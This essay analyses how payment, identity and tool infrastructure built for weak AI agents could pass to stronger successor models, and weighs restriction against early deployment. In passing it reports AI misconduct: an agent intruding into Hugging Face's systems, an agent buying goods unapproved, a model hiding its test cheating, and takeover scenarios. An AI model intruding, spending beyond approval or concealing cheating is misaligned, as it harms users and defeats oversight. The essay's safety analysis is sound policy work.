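# Infrastructure built for weak AI agents and inherited by stronger ones

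## What agent infrastructure is and how stronger models come to inherit it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions, such as buying goods or changing files, rather than only answering questions. Besides a model, it needs agent infrastructure, meaning the systems and shared protocols outside the agent through which it acts on people, other agents, and services such as shops, banks and company software. In 2025 and 2026, merchants, card networks, AI companies and cryptocurrency firms built many of these systems and protocols for agents that still made mistakes.

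An agent's developer can replace its model with a more capable one overnight, while the agent's accounts, payment credentials and software connections stay the same. The new model then starts with all the access that people gave the old one. Researchers and policy writers disagree about whether this makes serious harm more likely, and about what to do if it does.

### One purchase and its parts

Suppose a person in the United States asks ChatGPT for wireless headphones under $150, an example from The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. A "dot", OpenAI's name for an assistant that runs around the clock on its own computer in the cloud, looks through shops and fills a cart. Since 13 November 2026, some subscribers have also been able to let the dot pay, through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet.

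Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) describes the remaining steps. The person reviews the items, the total and the card, and approves the purchase with Face ID, a fingerprint or a similar check. The card network then issues a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, and the charge goes to the real card. Neither the dot nor the shop sees the real number. The shop's website has to recognise the dot as a permitted visitor, which is awkward for retailers that set up their defences to stop automated checkout. The shop's fraud system may still decline the charge.

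Two of the parts are inside the agent. One is the model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The other is the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The study uses "harness" only for the software that runs the loop and calls the tools and memory a "scaffold", but "harness" commonly covers both.

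Everything else in the purchase lies outside the agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws this boundary by comparing agent infrastructure to traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras, which change the road, whereas driver training changes the driver. Its definition covers systems designed to "mediate and influence" what agents do, but not the memory systems and cloud computing that keep an agent running. The wider sense of the term also includes systems whose only purpose is to give agents access. Influencing agents and giving them access are hard to separate in practice. The token in the headphones purchase, for example, lets the agent pay and also keeps the card number away from it.

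| Layer | What it does | Who builds it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool protocols | Give services a common format for describing functions that any compatible agent can call | Anthropic (Model Context Protocol, or MCP, the best known) |
| Machine-readable services | Let an agent read prices and stock or fill a cart without interpreting the page as a person would | Google and Shopify (Universal Commerce Protocol); OpenAI and Stripe (Agentic Commerce Protocol); shops that add WebMCP tools to their pages |
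| Identity | Lets an agent sign its web requests, so that a shop can check whose agent has arrived | Cloudflare (Web Bot Auth); Visa (Trusted Agent Protocol) |
| Authorisation and payment | Records what the person approved, and moves the money | Google (Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2); Mastercard (Verifiable Intent); card networks' tokens; Coinbase (x402) |
| Communication between agents | Lets one agent pass work to another or bargain with it | Google (Agent2Agent, or A2A) |

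The payment for the headphones went over a card network, one kind of payment rail, or system for moving money. An agent that needs a paid data lookup halfway through a task may use another. With x402, a web service requests payment as part of an ordinary web exchange, and the agent pays in stablecoins, which are crypto tokens that track a currency such as the dollar. These tokens move on public blockchains, which are permissionless, meaning that anyone who holds a key can use them without an operator's approval.

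Some of the layers are little used. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026 and had yet to see any that deliberately connected agents across business functions through explicit protocols, although such protocols already existed.

### Who builds the layers, and why

Companies that build infrastructure for agents mostly want more business. In August 2026 Shopify, whose software runs a large number of online shops, put WebMCP tools on every storefront that uses its Liquid templates, and it added checkout in September. With these tools, a web page lists the functions that an agent may call, such as a product search or a change to the cart. Without them, the shop depends on computer-use agents, which work through screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. Yoav Weiss gives the company's reasons in Shopify's *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026).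 Merchants keep their own site, brand and customers, and the agent works faster. A checkout took 10.3 seconds with the tools, against 27.4 with browser automation, and cost 58% less. The tools succeeded in 60 of 60 attempts and automation in 56 of 60. Shopify was testing its own product, and the difference in reliability is small, but the difference in speed is large.

Weiss also writes that people should not need a frontier model just to browse the web, and he hopes that simple models, perhaps running on the user's own device, will be enough. Infrastructure that serves this goal is designed for weak agents, because it lowers the skill a task demands.

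Payment companies have their own motives. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) presents the standard to merchants as a way to turn visits by agents into sales. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), which runs a working group on commerce standards, reports that Visa, Mastercard and American Express each issue limited credentials for agents, tied to their own networks. It found no open standard that works across networks. Google argues for AP2 on grounds of liability. The company says businesses will hesitate to accept agents if nobody can establish who authorised a purchase. AP2 therefore uses mandates, which are signed records of what a person has authorised an agent to buy or do, and within what limits.

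An assistant that can complete a purchase is worth more to AI companies than one that stops at checkout. OpenAI's first attempt, Instant Checkout, charged merchants 4% of each sale, which Fortune (2026) reported they found too expensive. OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now (Engadget, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT*, 2026). Crypto firms see a new class of customer. In July, one of these firms, MoonPay, launched PayBox, a wallet that people fill from a bank account or with cryptocurrency. A Claude or ChatGPT agent can then spend from it at any merchant equipped for agents (Fortune, 2026).

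OpenAI's agents could in principle buy from the more than 175 million merchant locations that accept Visa, according to The Next Web, but actual use appears low. Meta's agent, Muse, has over 10 million users, yet DoorDash and Uber report relatively few orders from AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. Amazon blocked Muse soon after its release, and Engadget reports that Delta and United also ban purchases by agents.

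Such blocks are a form of friction, which means anything that slows or blocks automated action, whether or not anyone meant it as a safeguard. A confusing page layout is friction, and so is a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to tell people from bots, which stops authorised shopping agents as well as fraudsters. Much of the work of building agent infrastructure is removing friction. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI tells websites that they need to make sure they do not inadvertently block agents.

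Face ID is a different sort of obstacle because it is a credential check, which requires a verified identity, a key or a person's approval. A better model gets through a confusing page more easily, but skill alone does not get it past a credential check.

### Inheritance and overhang

A successor is a more capable model that replaces an earlier one behind the same accounts, tools and permissions. It needs no special arrangement to inherit access, because access usually belongs to an account, a card or a key rather than to the model. PayBox, for example, serves agents from two rival companies. A shop that checks a signed request learns which operator's agent sent it, and the operator can keep its key when it changes the model. One of AAIF's goals is for merchants to be able to support a commerce protocol without choosing the customer's agent. This is good for competition, but it also means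 that merchants make no new decision when a much stronger model starts running a familiar agent.

TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI unveiled its dots on 29 September 2026, less than a day after delaying its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. The dots launched on the existing GPT-6 Astra. The delay did not stop OpenAI from expanding what its agents could use. The dots came with a browser, a cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. Qazinform's *OpenAI unveils Dots as Meta’s Muse reshapes AI assistant race* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also testing specialist dots for companies, with their own identities and credentials, for work such as procurement and invoices. The wallet followed about six weeks after the launch. If OpenAI one day runs the dots on GPT-6.1 Astra or a later model, that model will have all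 of this from the start.

As long as a person approves each purchase, a successor can spend no more than that person agrees to, though it might be better at persuading them. Qazinform also reports that the research dots do in the background has read-only access to connected apps. These limits can change. OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, category or period, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, and a successor would then inherit a budget. A successor would also inherit security flaws. AAIF cites research from July 2026 that found 33 vulnerabilities in three platforms for agent commerce, with attacks that worked whichever model ran the agent.

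An overhang is unused potential that builds up while something holds it back and is released all at once when the obstacle is removed. The worry here is an infrastructure overhang, in which a stronger model can immediately use access already set up for weak agents, so its effects arrive suddenly.

People who write about AI more often discuss a "capability overhang", the gap between what models can do and what people use them for. In an infrastructure overhang, models have access that they are not yet able to exploit. If dots could already run a household's grocery shopping well but hardly anyone asked them to, that would be a capability overhang. The low order numbers from DoorDash and Uber may partly reflect one, though clumsy agents and blocked websites would produce the same numbers. New tools and payment credentials shrink the capability overhang by helping people use the abilities models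 already have. Any access beyond what present models can exploit adds to the infrastructure overhang and remains available to the next model.

The size of an infrastructure overhang therefore depends on how much access today's agents have but cannot yet exploit, and on how much of it a successor can use without a further credential check. How suddenly the effects appear depends on the size of the step between models. If developers release a slightly better model every few months, people see the effects grow gradually. A long pause on stronger models, while businesses keep building for the weak ones, makes the step bigger.

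### The policy that raises the question

The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023) proposes such a pause in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (last revised March 2025). Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He finds the usual definition of artificial general intelligence, "human-level AI", too vague because it leaves open which humans and which abilities. On the essay's website, he defines it as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), generality and intelligence. He argues that systems with all three ["must not be built until we can guarantee they are secure"], and that developers should instead build "Tool AI", powerful systems that stay under human direction.

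The criterion applies only to systems that combine intelligence, generality and autonomy. A chess engine plays brilliantly on its own but does nothing else, so it lacks generality. A chatbot that answers hard questions on any subject but takes no action lacks autonomy. A weak general agent, which will attempt any errand but fails at difficult ones, lacks intelligence and so stays legal. By itself, the criterion does not limit the payment credentials, tool protocols and machine-readable shops that companies build for such agents.

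"Weak" is relative, and there is no agreed measure of where high intelligence begins. A strict reader might already put dots over the line, while others would reply that an agent which needs a fingerprint for each purchase is not very autonomous. Wherever the line falls, the prohibition is written to end when someone can guarantee security, and it could fail earlier if a developer broke it or misjudged its own model. In each case, the first strong system would arrive in an economy that had spent years preparing for weak ones. Something similar happened at OpenAI in the autumn, on a small scale and with no law involved.

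There are four competing views on what to do. Some people would restrict weak agents, or the access that businesses build for them, arguing that every new connection adds to what a dangerous successor can do on its first day. Advocates of early deployment say that society learns to cope with agents by living with weak ones, and that holding them back only makes the later shock larger. Others, including Chan and colleagues, would build controls into the infrastructure now: attribution, which links an action to a particular agent and to the person or company responsible for it; interruption, which stops an agent while it is acting; and rollback, which voids or reverses its actions afterwards. Sceptics think the infrastructure matters little, because a model capable enough to do great harm could work through the screens and accounts that people already use.

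## The case that infrastructure for weak agents makes stronger ones more dangerous

People who would restrict weak agents, or the access that businesses build for them, can rest their case on five premises:

1. The harm an AI system can do depends on its access as well as its capability.
2. Weak agents do little damage, so companies feel able to build access for them.
3. That access stays in place when a more capable model takes over.
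4. Safeguards that people designed for weak agents then have to hold against a strong one.
5. By then people depend on the access, and withdrawing it is costly.

A strong model is therefore more dangerous if it arrives after years of building infrastructure for weak agents. The argument holds even if weak agents do no harm. A long run of shopping trips without incident strengthens it, because good experience with weak agents persuades companies to give them more access.

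A search found no single work that makes the whole argument, so the version above combines points from several writers. Most of them write about loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with great difficulty, or not at all. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, comes closest. They argue that commercial and strategic pressure will keep widening what AI systems can reach until one of them could cause a catastrophe, but they do not single out infrastructure built for weak agents. The essay *The Agency Overhang*, despite its similar name, is about a different risk, that models with poor planning compared with their other abilities could become dangerous quickly once their planning catches up.

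### Access as a cause of harm

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives three conditions that would all have to hold for people to lose control of an AI system. The system must have capabilities that could undermine human control, it must tend to use them that way, and people must deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity.

Three features of a deployment matter most, according to the same report. Criticality is the importance of the systems the AI works with, such as power grids or banks. Access means the channels and resources through which it can affect the world, such as the internet, cloud computing and tools. Permissions are the actions it may take, such as running code, opening accounts or making payments. An agent that can create cloud servers has an opportunity to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. OpenAI's dots have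 wide access, since they connect to thousands of apps. Their permission to spend is narrow as long as a person approves each purchase, and buying headphones doesn't involve a critical system. If a company let a dot handle its invoices, the dot's criticality, access and permissions would all increase.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of real incidents in which AI systems may have schemed, argues that even if agents' tendency to misbehave stays the same, the damage grows as people entrust them with more money and more important systems. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools built for MCP, traces some past incidents to agents having tools for irreversible actions, such as sending emails or changing databases.

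Money is an especially flexible form of access. Denton (2025) points out that an agent with funds could hire people for tasks it cannot do, buy computing power to copy itself, or pay for advertising to influence opinion. The post, *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, appeared on the Bank of England's staff blog and gives Denton's own views.

The best objection to this case is that a sufficiently capable model can get access that nobody gave it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, found an autonomous agent inside its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Hugging Face and OpenAI attributed the intrusion to two OpenAI models, one of them unreleased. Stix and colleagues also accept that advanced systems might one day get around limits on their access or manipulate people into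 lifting them.

If skill can replace access in this way, the infrastructure matters less as models improve. The premise would then be most plausible for models that are good enough to exploit the access they inherit but not good enough to break in or talk their way past a credential check. It is unknown how wide this range of ability is or how long models stay in it.

### How access gets ahead of safeguards

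In 2025 a journalist asked Operator, an early OpenAI agent, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31, including a priority fee and a tip, without asking first. Stix and colleagues classify this as a "deviation", an event that causes some inconvenience but is easy to contain. They place it far below the threshold at which the United States counts an event as a national risk. Errors this small are easy to tolerate, so they give a company little reason to hold back.

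*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reported that technology companies were holding back agents that could make purchases on their own, because an agent connected to a bank account could drain it. Less than two years later, OpenAI gave dots a wallet. This only partly fits the premise, because OpenAI kept some of its caution by hiding the card number and requiring a fingerprint or face scan.

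GovAI's *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?* predicts that companies will build both infrastructure that helps users control agents and infrastructure that lets agents interact with others, because people will use agents more if both work. This is the best objection to the idea that weak agents lead companies to build access without protection. But GovAI treats infrastructure for managing systemic, society-wide risks as a separate category, and does not include it among the kinds that companies have most reason to build. Customers will pay for protection against an agent buying a $31 carton of eggs, but it is less clear who would pay for protection against thousands of agents failing at once.

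*How are AI agents used?* warns that because many agents run on the same few models, one bad model update could cause simultaneous failures across financial systems or critical infrastructure.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, describe the general pattern behind the update problem. A company gives an agent tools and permissions at deployment, and the model, the tools and the software around them keep changing afterwards. A failure that appears late may therefore come from a permission that someone set too broadly at the start.

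An agent does not have to keep its access when its model changes, however. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each grant of authority come with a fixed ceiling and a list of the changes under which it stays valid. If the new model is not on the list, the system suspends the grant before the agent's next significant action. Evidence of good performance can widen the agent's active authority up to the ceiling, but only the user can raise the ceiling. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would recalculate an agent's authority whenever a relevant change undermined the evidence that justified it, even if the agent's identity and credentials stayed the same. Both proposals are at an early stage. Zhang and Zhang prove that actions stay under the ceiling if, among other things, a monitor outside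 the agent's control checks every action. Shajari tested a trading agent's controls in prepared scenarios with a simulated broker.

Even a perfect ceiling on an agent's authority limits only what it may do. Zhang and Zhang separate authority from competence, which is what the agent can infer or plan. If an agent has permission to email a company's customers, a weak model might send a confusing message, while a strong one with hidden aims might persuade hundreds of customers to reveal their passwords. A safeguard that checks only whether the agent may send email will allow both. Spending caps hold up better, because $200 is the same limit for any model.

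It is harder to say whether safeguards in general fall behind. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran two tabletop exercises in which participants talked through a loss of control at a leading AI company. The institute concluded that monitoring and response lagged well behind the abilities of current and near-future models. Such exercises can expose gaps in a plan, but their outcomes depend heavily on the scenario the organisers wrote.

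There are two good replies to this argument. Defenders can use better models too, and Hugging Face relied substantially on its own AI-based defences to detect the July intrusion. Stronger models may also make fewer mistakes. The more severe incidents in *Scheming in the wild* included deleted databases, a flash crash and an infrastructure outage, and the study suggests that poor understanding of instructions or consequences may explain them better than scheming does. A more competent successor with the same access might cause fewer such accidents. It would be more dangerous only if it had bad aims or someone with bad aims were directing it.

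### Dependence and the state of vulnerability

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) warns that seeking profit and efficiency may lead societies to depend on agents for essential functions, such as providing government services or operating infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues note that competition may lead companies to invest less in safeguards, including limits on access and permissions, when these are expensive or slow to develop.

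Based on these pressures, Stix and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving and companies to keep granting wider access, because the gains from doing so will grow. They argue that society will eventually reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong. The trigger could be misalignment, where a system's goals differ from what people intended, or a malfunction. In one harmless malfunction they cite, older OpenAI models explained the word "distribute" when users asked what the string "SolidGoldMagikarp" referred to.

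Since nobody can rule out malfunctions in advance, Stix and colleagues conclude that most paths from a state of vulnerability end in loss of control. The reasoning resembles compound probability. If the chance of a serious malfunction were a constant 1% a year, the chance of at least one in 50 years would be about 40%. But much of the conclusion follows from the definition of a state of vulnerability, in which a trigger is enough to cause loss of control. The harder question is whether any real deployment will ever meet that definition. Stix and colleagues present this part of their work as theoretical and do not estimate how likely such a state is.

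Denton disputes that access is hard to take back, at least for payments. Payments pass through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging systems, which already have to watch for money laundering and breaches of sanctions. These institutions could also cut off an agent, and could relax the rules later if fears proved exaggerated. Amazon's block on Meta's agent, Muse, suggests that blocking agents does little harm while they bring in few orders. It would do more harm once companies ran their purchasing through agents, because the purchasing would stop too. Officials could still have agents cut off, but they would hesitate longer before doing so.

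The findings that would decide between these positions differ from premise to premise.

| Premise | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm depends on access | In tests, a strong model does far more harm with ready-made tools and credentials than with an ordinary browser | The same model does about as much harm either way |
| Weak agents justify access | Companies widen permissions and give low losses as the reason | Companies would have built the same connections for ordinary software and human customers |
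| Access persists | Most services keep an agent's grants alive through a change of model | Services commonly suspend grants until someone approves the new model |
| Safeguards fall behind | Monitors and approval steps catch a smaller share of harmful actions with each new model | The share holds steady as defenders upgrade their own tools |
| Withdrawal is costly | Companies leave risky access open after an incident because customers rely on it | Companies cut agents off quickly and lose little |

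### What people who hold these views ask for

Stix and colleagues make the most detailed request, proposing a framework that policymakers could use now to limit deployment context, affordances and permissions. Deployment context is where a system works and what job it does there, so scanning archives for an army is a different context from choosing targets for it. Affordances are the opportunities that a system's surroundings give it to affect the world, and permissions determine which of these it may use. For example, an agent that can reach a social media site has an affordance, but it may have permission only to read posts.

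Under the framework, a company would first ask whether an agent needs an affordance for its task. If it does, the company would consider every action the affordance makes possible and grant the narrowest permissions that let the agent do its job. It would review these decisions at set intervals and whenever the risk changed, which would presumably include the arrival of a much stronger model. Stix and colleagues would reject some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

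The framework has a practical advantage because nobody has to know beforehand which capabilities are dangerous, a question on which researchers disagree. But its limits make agents less useful. Stix and colleagues themselves expect economic pressure to weaken the limits, and they would then rely on several layers of testing, monitoring and emergency planning.

Mitchell and colleagues, all at Hugging Face, argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because such agents could override human control. They rank AI systems on a five-level scale by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. In the middle, the model chooses which tools to use and how. At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent can write and run its own code beyond limits that people have set. Mitchell and colleagues prefer semi-autonomous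 systems that people can reliably override, with better methods of checking that the systems stay within their limits. To show the value of human judgement, they cite a false alarm in which computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and people discovered the error by comparing different warning systems.

They reviewed research, product marketing and news to reason about how autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency, but they did not measure harm at each level of autonomy. They also find that greater autonomy can make agents more helpful, which is in tension with their conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit.

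Mitchell and colleagues' proposal would not prevent an infrastructure overhang. Their scale ranks systems by who decides what happens next, not by the accounts, cards and services a system can reach. Companies are now building tools and wallets for the kind of semi-autonomous agents they favour. A successor could inherit all of these without reaching the top level of the scale. If it were later allowed to run its own code, it would reach that level with its access already in place.

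Denton suggests that governments could require registration of wallets controlled by agents, cap their spending, and prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. Someone who accepts all five premises might go further and keep agents off permissionless payment networks altogether, since no operator there can refuse a dangerous successor. Neither Denton nor Stix and colleagues ask for this. Denton thinks authorities have enough control for now through the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money.

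The remaining option is delay. Aguirre would hold back strong systems until someone can guarantee their security, but the overhang argument is also a reason to delay giving agents access. Companies could wait to connect agents to important systems until safeguards had worked in tests against models stronger than those on sale. People would go without useful services in the meantime. A general delay would also hold up protective infrastructure, which Chan and colleagues expect to help safeguard society as agents become more capable. A narrower delay would have to separate the parts that give access from the parts that control it, but some parts, such as card tokens, do both.

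## The case for deploying weak agents early

Restricting weak agents does not stop companies from improving the models those agents would run on. If a government banned shopping agents now and lifted the ban three years later, the first agents people used would run on much stronger models. Shops, banks and employers would adopt them all at once, with no experience of how such agents fail. Advocates of early deployment think this sudden adoption makes a capability overhang more dangerous than an infrastructure overhang.

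### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, made an early version of the argument in 2023. The centre's evaluations team was testing how well language models could act as agents, and some people feared that publishing the results would help companies build better agents. Christiano answered that speeding up language-model agents was neutral or maybe positive for safety.

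Part of Christiano's reasoning was that agents like AutoGPT seemed an unusually safe way to build a powerful system. These programs split a goal into steps and ask a language model to carry out each one. People can read the steps, and the model's guess about what a person would approve of shapes each one. Better agent design also lets developers reach a given level of usefulness with a weaker model, and he thought weaker models were less likely to deceive the people training them.

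He also argued that if companies spent only millions of dollars on agents while spending billions on larger models, many easy improvements to agents would be left unmade. He compared these to dry tinder. Someone would eventually invest heavily in agents, and progress would be very fast at a time when the models were already dangerous. Early work would make some of the easy improvements before then.

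Christiano guessed that speeding AI up by one day through better agents would give back half a day later on, though he was sympathetic to anything from 0 to 0.9. He valued a later day at about twice an early one, because researchers would have more realistic systems to study and governments respond mainly to what AI can visibly do. If *c* is the share of a day that comes back and *v* is the value of a later day relative to an early one, one day of acceleration has a net value of *cv* − 1. His central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. With *v* still at 2, the result is +0.8 at *c* = 0.9 and −1 if nothing comes back. So "neutral" here mostly means that he didn't know whether the net effect was good or bad. He said he would strongly discourage anyone from speeding up agents as a way of improving safety.

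Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to the claim about safety. He saw little evidence that splitting tasks into readable steps improved performance, and he thought AutoGPT did not really work. He expected the fastest route to good agents to be end-to-end training, in which developers let a model attempt whole tasks in complicated environments and reward it for results. He thought such agents would be hard to audit and considered this among the worst ways for AI to develop. Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in sentences that imitated human reasoning. He guessed that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference, and offered to bet on it.

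Habryka was right about the training. OpenAI said it trained Deep Research, an agent it released in early 2025, end to end with reinforcement learning, which rewards results. Christiano was right that reasoning in words would matter a great deal, and today's agents still write out much of their reasoning on hard tasks. But that reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that they could catch a model cheating on coding tasks by reading its reasoning. When they penalised it for thinking about cheating, it often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it.

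AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, lists leaving a model's written reasoning alone during training among the safer but more expensive ways to build it. Companies must therefore choose to spend more if they want readable agents, which makes Christiano's first reason much weaker. The argument from investment does not depend on how companies train agents, and it is the part that matters for infrastructure.

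### The gap between internal and public models

A more recent version of the case concerns the release of models. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to offer to the public because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic gave selected technology companies access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could strengthen their defences first.

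AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment*, written around late June 2026, recommends against delaying a model's public release without also slowing its development and its use inside the company. The group is best known for AI 2027, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and lose control of the result. The post gives one person's views and appeared on the group's second blog. Reletter's directory entry, *AI Futures Research Notes*, lists Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo as the blog's writers.

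A company first uses a new model internally, where it helps to build the next one. That next model may be the one capable of taking over. Even if it acts only after its release, its goals depend on the model that helped to build it. In the scenario AI 2027, a system called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, which does not share human goals. Company and government leaders defer to Agent-5 by December. AI kills humans in 2030, years after the last good chance to intervene. Checks before public release therefore come late in the process.

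METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) gives some support for this emphasis on internal use. It points out that thieves can steal a model and employees can misuse one before any customer sees it. A few weeks after the post appeared, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and one of those models was unreleased.

Delay also has drawbacks. While only a company and a few officials know what the best models can do, the public and most of government cannot react to them. Outside safety researchers have to study older systems, and only a few people can use the strongest tools. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an earlier essay, guesses that a leading capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. Even if that period never got longer, the gap in ability between secret and public models would grow if AI sped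 up research.

One alternative to early deployment is to publish information about the model without releasing it. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* supports this and calls for independent audits, published performance figures and funded access for researchers. The AI Futures post argues that limited access misses most of the benefit, because people discover what a model can do only when many of them use it.

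Misuse is the hardest objection, because criminals can use a public model too. The author's answer depends on the time horizon. Over weeks or months, delay probably reduces the risk of AI-assisted attacks. Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear, since release also helps defenders and lets everyone see which dangers are real. In the long run, delay is likely to be harmful, because the worst threats may come from technologies that do not exist yet, in which case general preparedness matters more than any particular defence. Biological weapons may differ from hacking in that they probably favour the attacker more, but companies can have models refuse requests for help with them without hindering defenders much.

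A disciplined society could also keep public models permanently weaker than internal ones, so that defenders always had the better tools. The author thinks this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term. But it would be expensive, and if a much stronger model got out, people would be unprepared for it.

The author names several other doubts:

- Public models speed up rival companies, which can use them for research or train new systems on their outputs. The author calls this plausibly the biggest cost of release.
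- Delaying release may be a useful political step towards delaying internal use. The author accepts this possibility and asks people who have that plan to say so.
- Some models may be so dangerous that nobody should train them at all.

The author wants companies to release models publicly before using them internally once the models are close to automating AI research. Later proposals from AI Futures Project turn this idea into a possible rule that companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The June post's author suspects that laws that delay release, such as California's SB 53, may do more harm than good, but is "far from confident" of it.

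The philosopher Bostrom (2026) takes nearly the opposite view on timing. In his models, which count only the interests of people alive now, the best course is often to move quickly to highly capable AI and then pause briefly before full deployment. That pause would create the gap that the AI Futures author fears. He adds that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good.

### What carries over to infrastructure

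None of this is about wallets or tool protocols, and only some of it applies to them.

The argument about public awareness applies well to commercial infrastructure. People learn little about what a model would do with a bank card if it can only answer questions. If officials respond to what they see, they need to see agents placing orders and making mistakes, which requires payment credentials and connections to shops. The argument about internal use hardly applies. An agent doing research inside an AI company works with the company's own computers and code and doesn't need a shop's checkout tools, so holding back commercial infrastructure would not stop an Agent-4, and building it early would not make one easier to notice.

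Releasing infrastructure also mostly avoids the biggest drawback of releasing models, which is that rivals can learn from a public model's outputs. A rival learns little about training a model from a payment token that stands in for a Visa card.

However, infrastructure outlasts the agents that justified it. After a company retires a weak model, society keeps the experience it gained from using it, but any connections that shops and banks built for the agent also remain, ready for its successor. The case for early release is therefore stronger for letting people use weak agents than for giving those agents lasting access. A company could do the first without the second by letting grants of access lapse whenever the model changes, as in the proposals for capped authority described earlier. People would still get years of practice with agents, but they would have to approve them again after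 each change.

Advocates of early deployment can argue that a very strong agent would get access quickly whatever happened beforehand. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says the misaligned systems in the AI 2027 scenario spread through the company and the government because they are so capable, and perhaps partly through persuasion. If that is realistic, refusing to connect weak agents today would only briefly delay stronger agents' access.

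Past use of software gives a reason to expect slower adoption of agents where mistakes are serious. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, organisations that use software to predict crime, insurance losses or child maltreatment mostly rely on decades-old statistical methods, largely because they cannot foresee how complex models will fail. Such organisations would probably not rush to adopt agents as soon as a ban ended, though online shops might. A jump in use is therefore less of a worry, and holding back agents in those fields also gives up less experience than it may seem, because few of these organisations would have adopted them anyway.

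### Learning from small failures

OpenAI calls its version of the argument iterative deployment. The company releases systems in stages so that it and everyone else can find problems while the systems are still weak. It did this cautiously with GPT-2 in 2019, releasing four sizes of the model between February and November, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to 1.5 billion.

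Release exposes faults that testing misses. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* notes that Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users and tried to seduce or manipulate them, and that people bypassed ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its launch. Unlike defenders of iterative deployment, the centre takes these cases as a reason to regulate before deployment. If testing cannot find every danger, a company that releases a system to learn about it exposes the public to the dangers that remain.

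The value of deploying weak agents early depends on whether their small failures resemble the large failures of stronger ones. People learned something about agents that buy without asking when Operator bought eggs for $31, and a stronger agent with a larger budget could make the same mistake. Banks can also learn from weak agents how to handle disputed purchases, and shops can learn which agents to let in. Weak agents are much less useful for learning about agents that hide their aims, since a weak agent that tried would probably do it badly, and a long run of successful purchases is poor evidence that an agent isn't doing so.

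In 2025 Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, called the time societies have for this kind of adjustment an "adaptation buffer". It begins when a leading developer first reaches a capability and ends when that capability becomes cheap and widespread. Toner wants people to use that time to strengthen their defences. Her idea supports showing the capability early to people who can prepare for it, but it fits early deployment imperfectly, because the buffer lasts only while most people lack the capability.

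For agents, the length of the buffer depends partly on infrastructure. If a new model has to wait months for shops and banks to connect it, they can use that time to prepare. But if Meta put a much stronger model behind Muse, the model would inherit Muse's access and could reach all of its users at once, so the buffer could run out before anyone noticed it had started.

### Using up investment or causing it

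Christiano's argument depends on early work on agents reducing the work left for later. Its main weakness is that successful products attract investment. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* predicts that investors will release products to gauge the returns before deciding whether to invest more. If a weak agent sells well, the next round of spending grows, and some of it pays for stronger models. Christiano accepted that better agents would raise investment in AI generally, but he thought the effect was small compared with the money already arriving.

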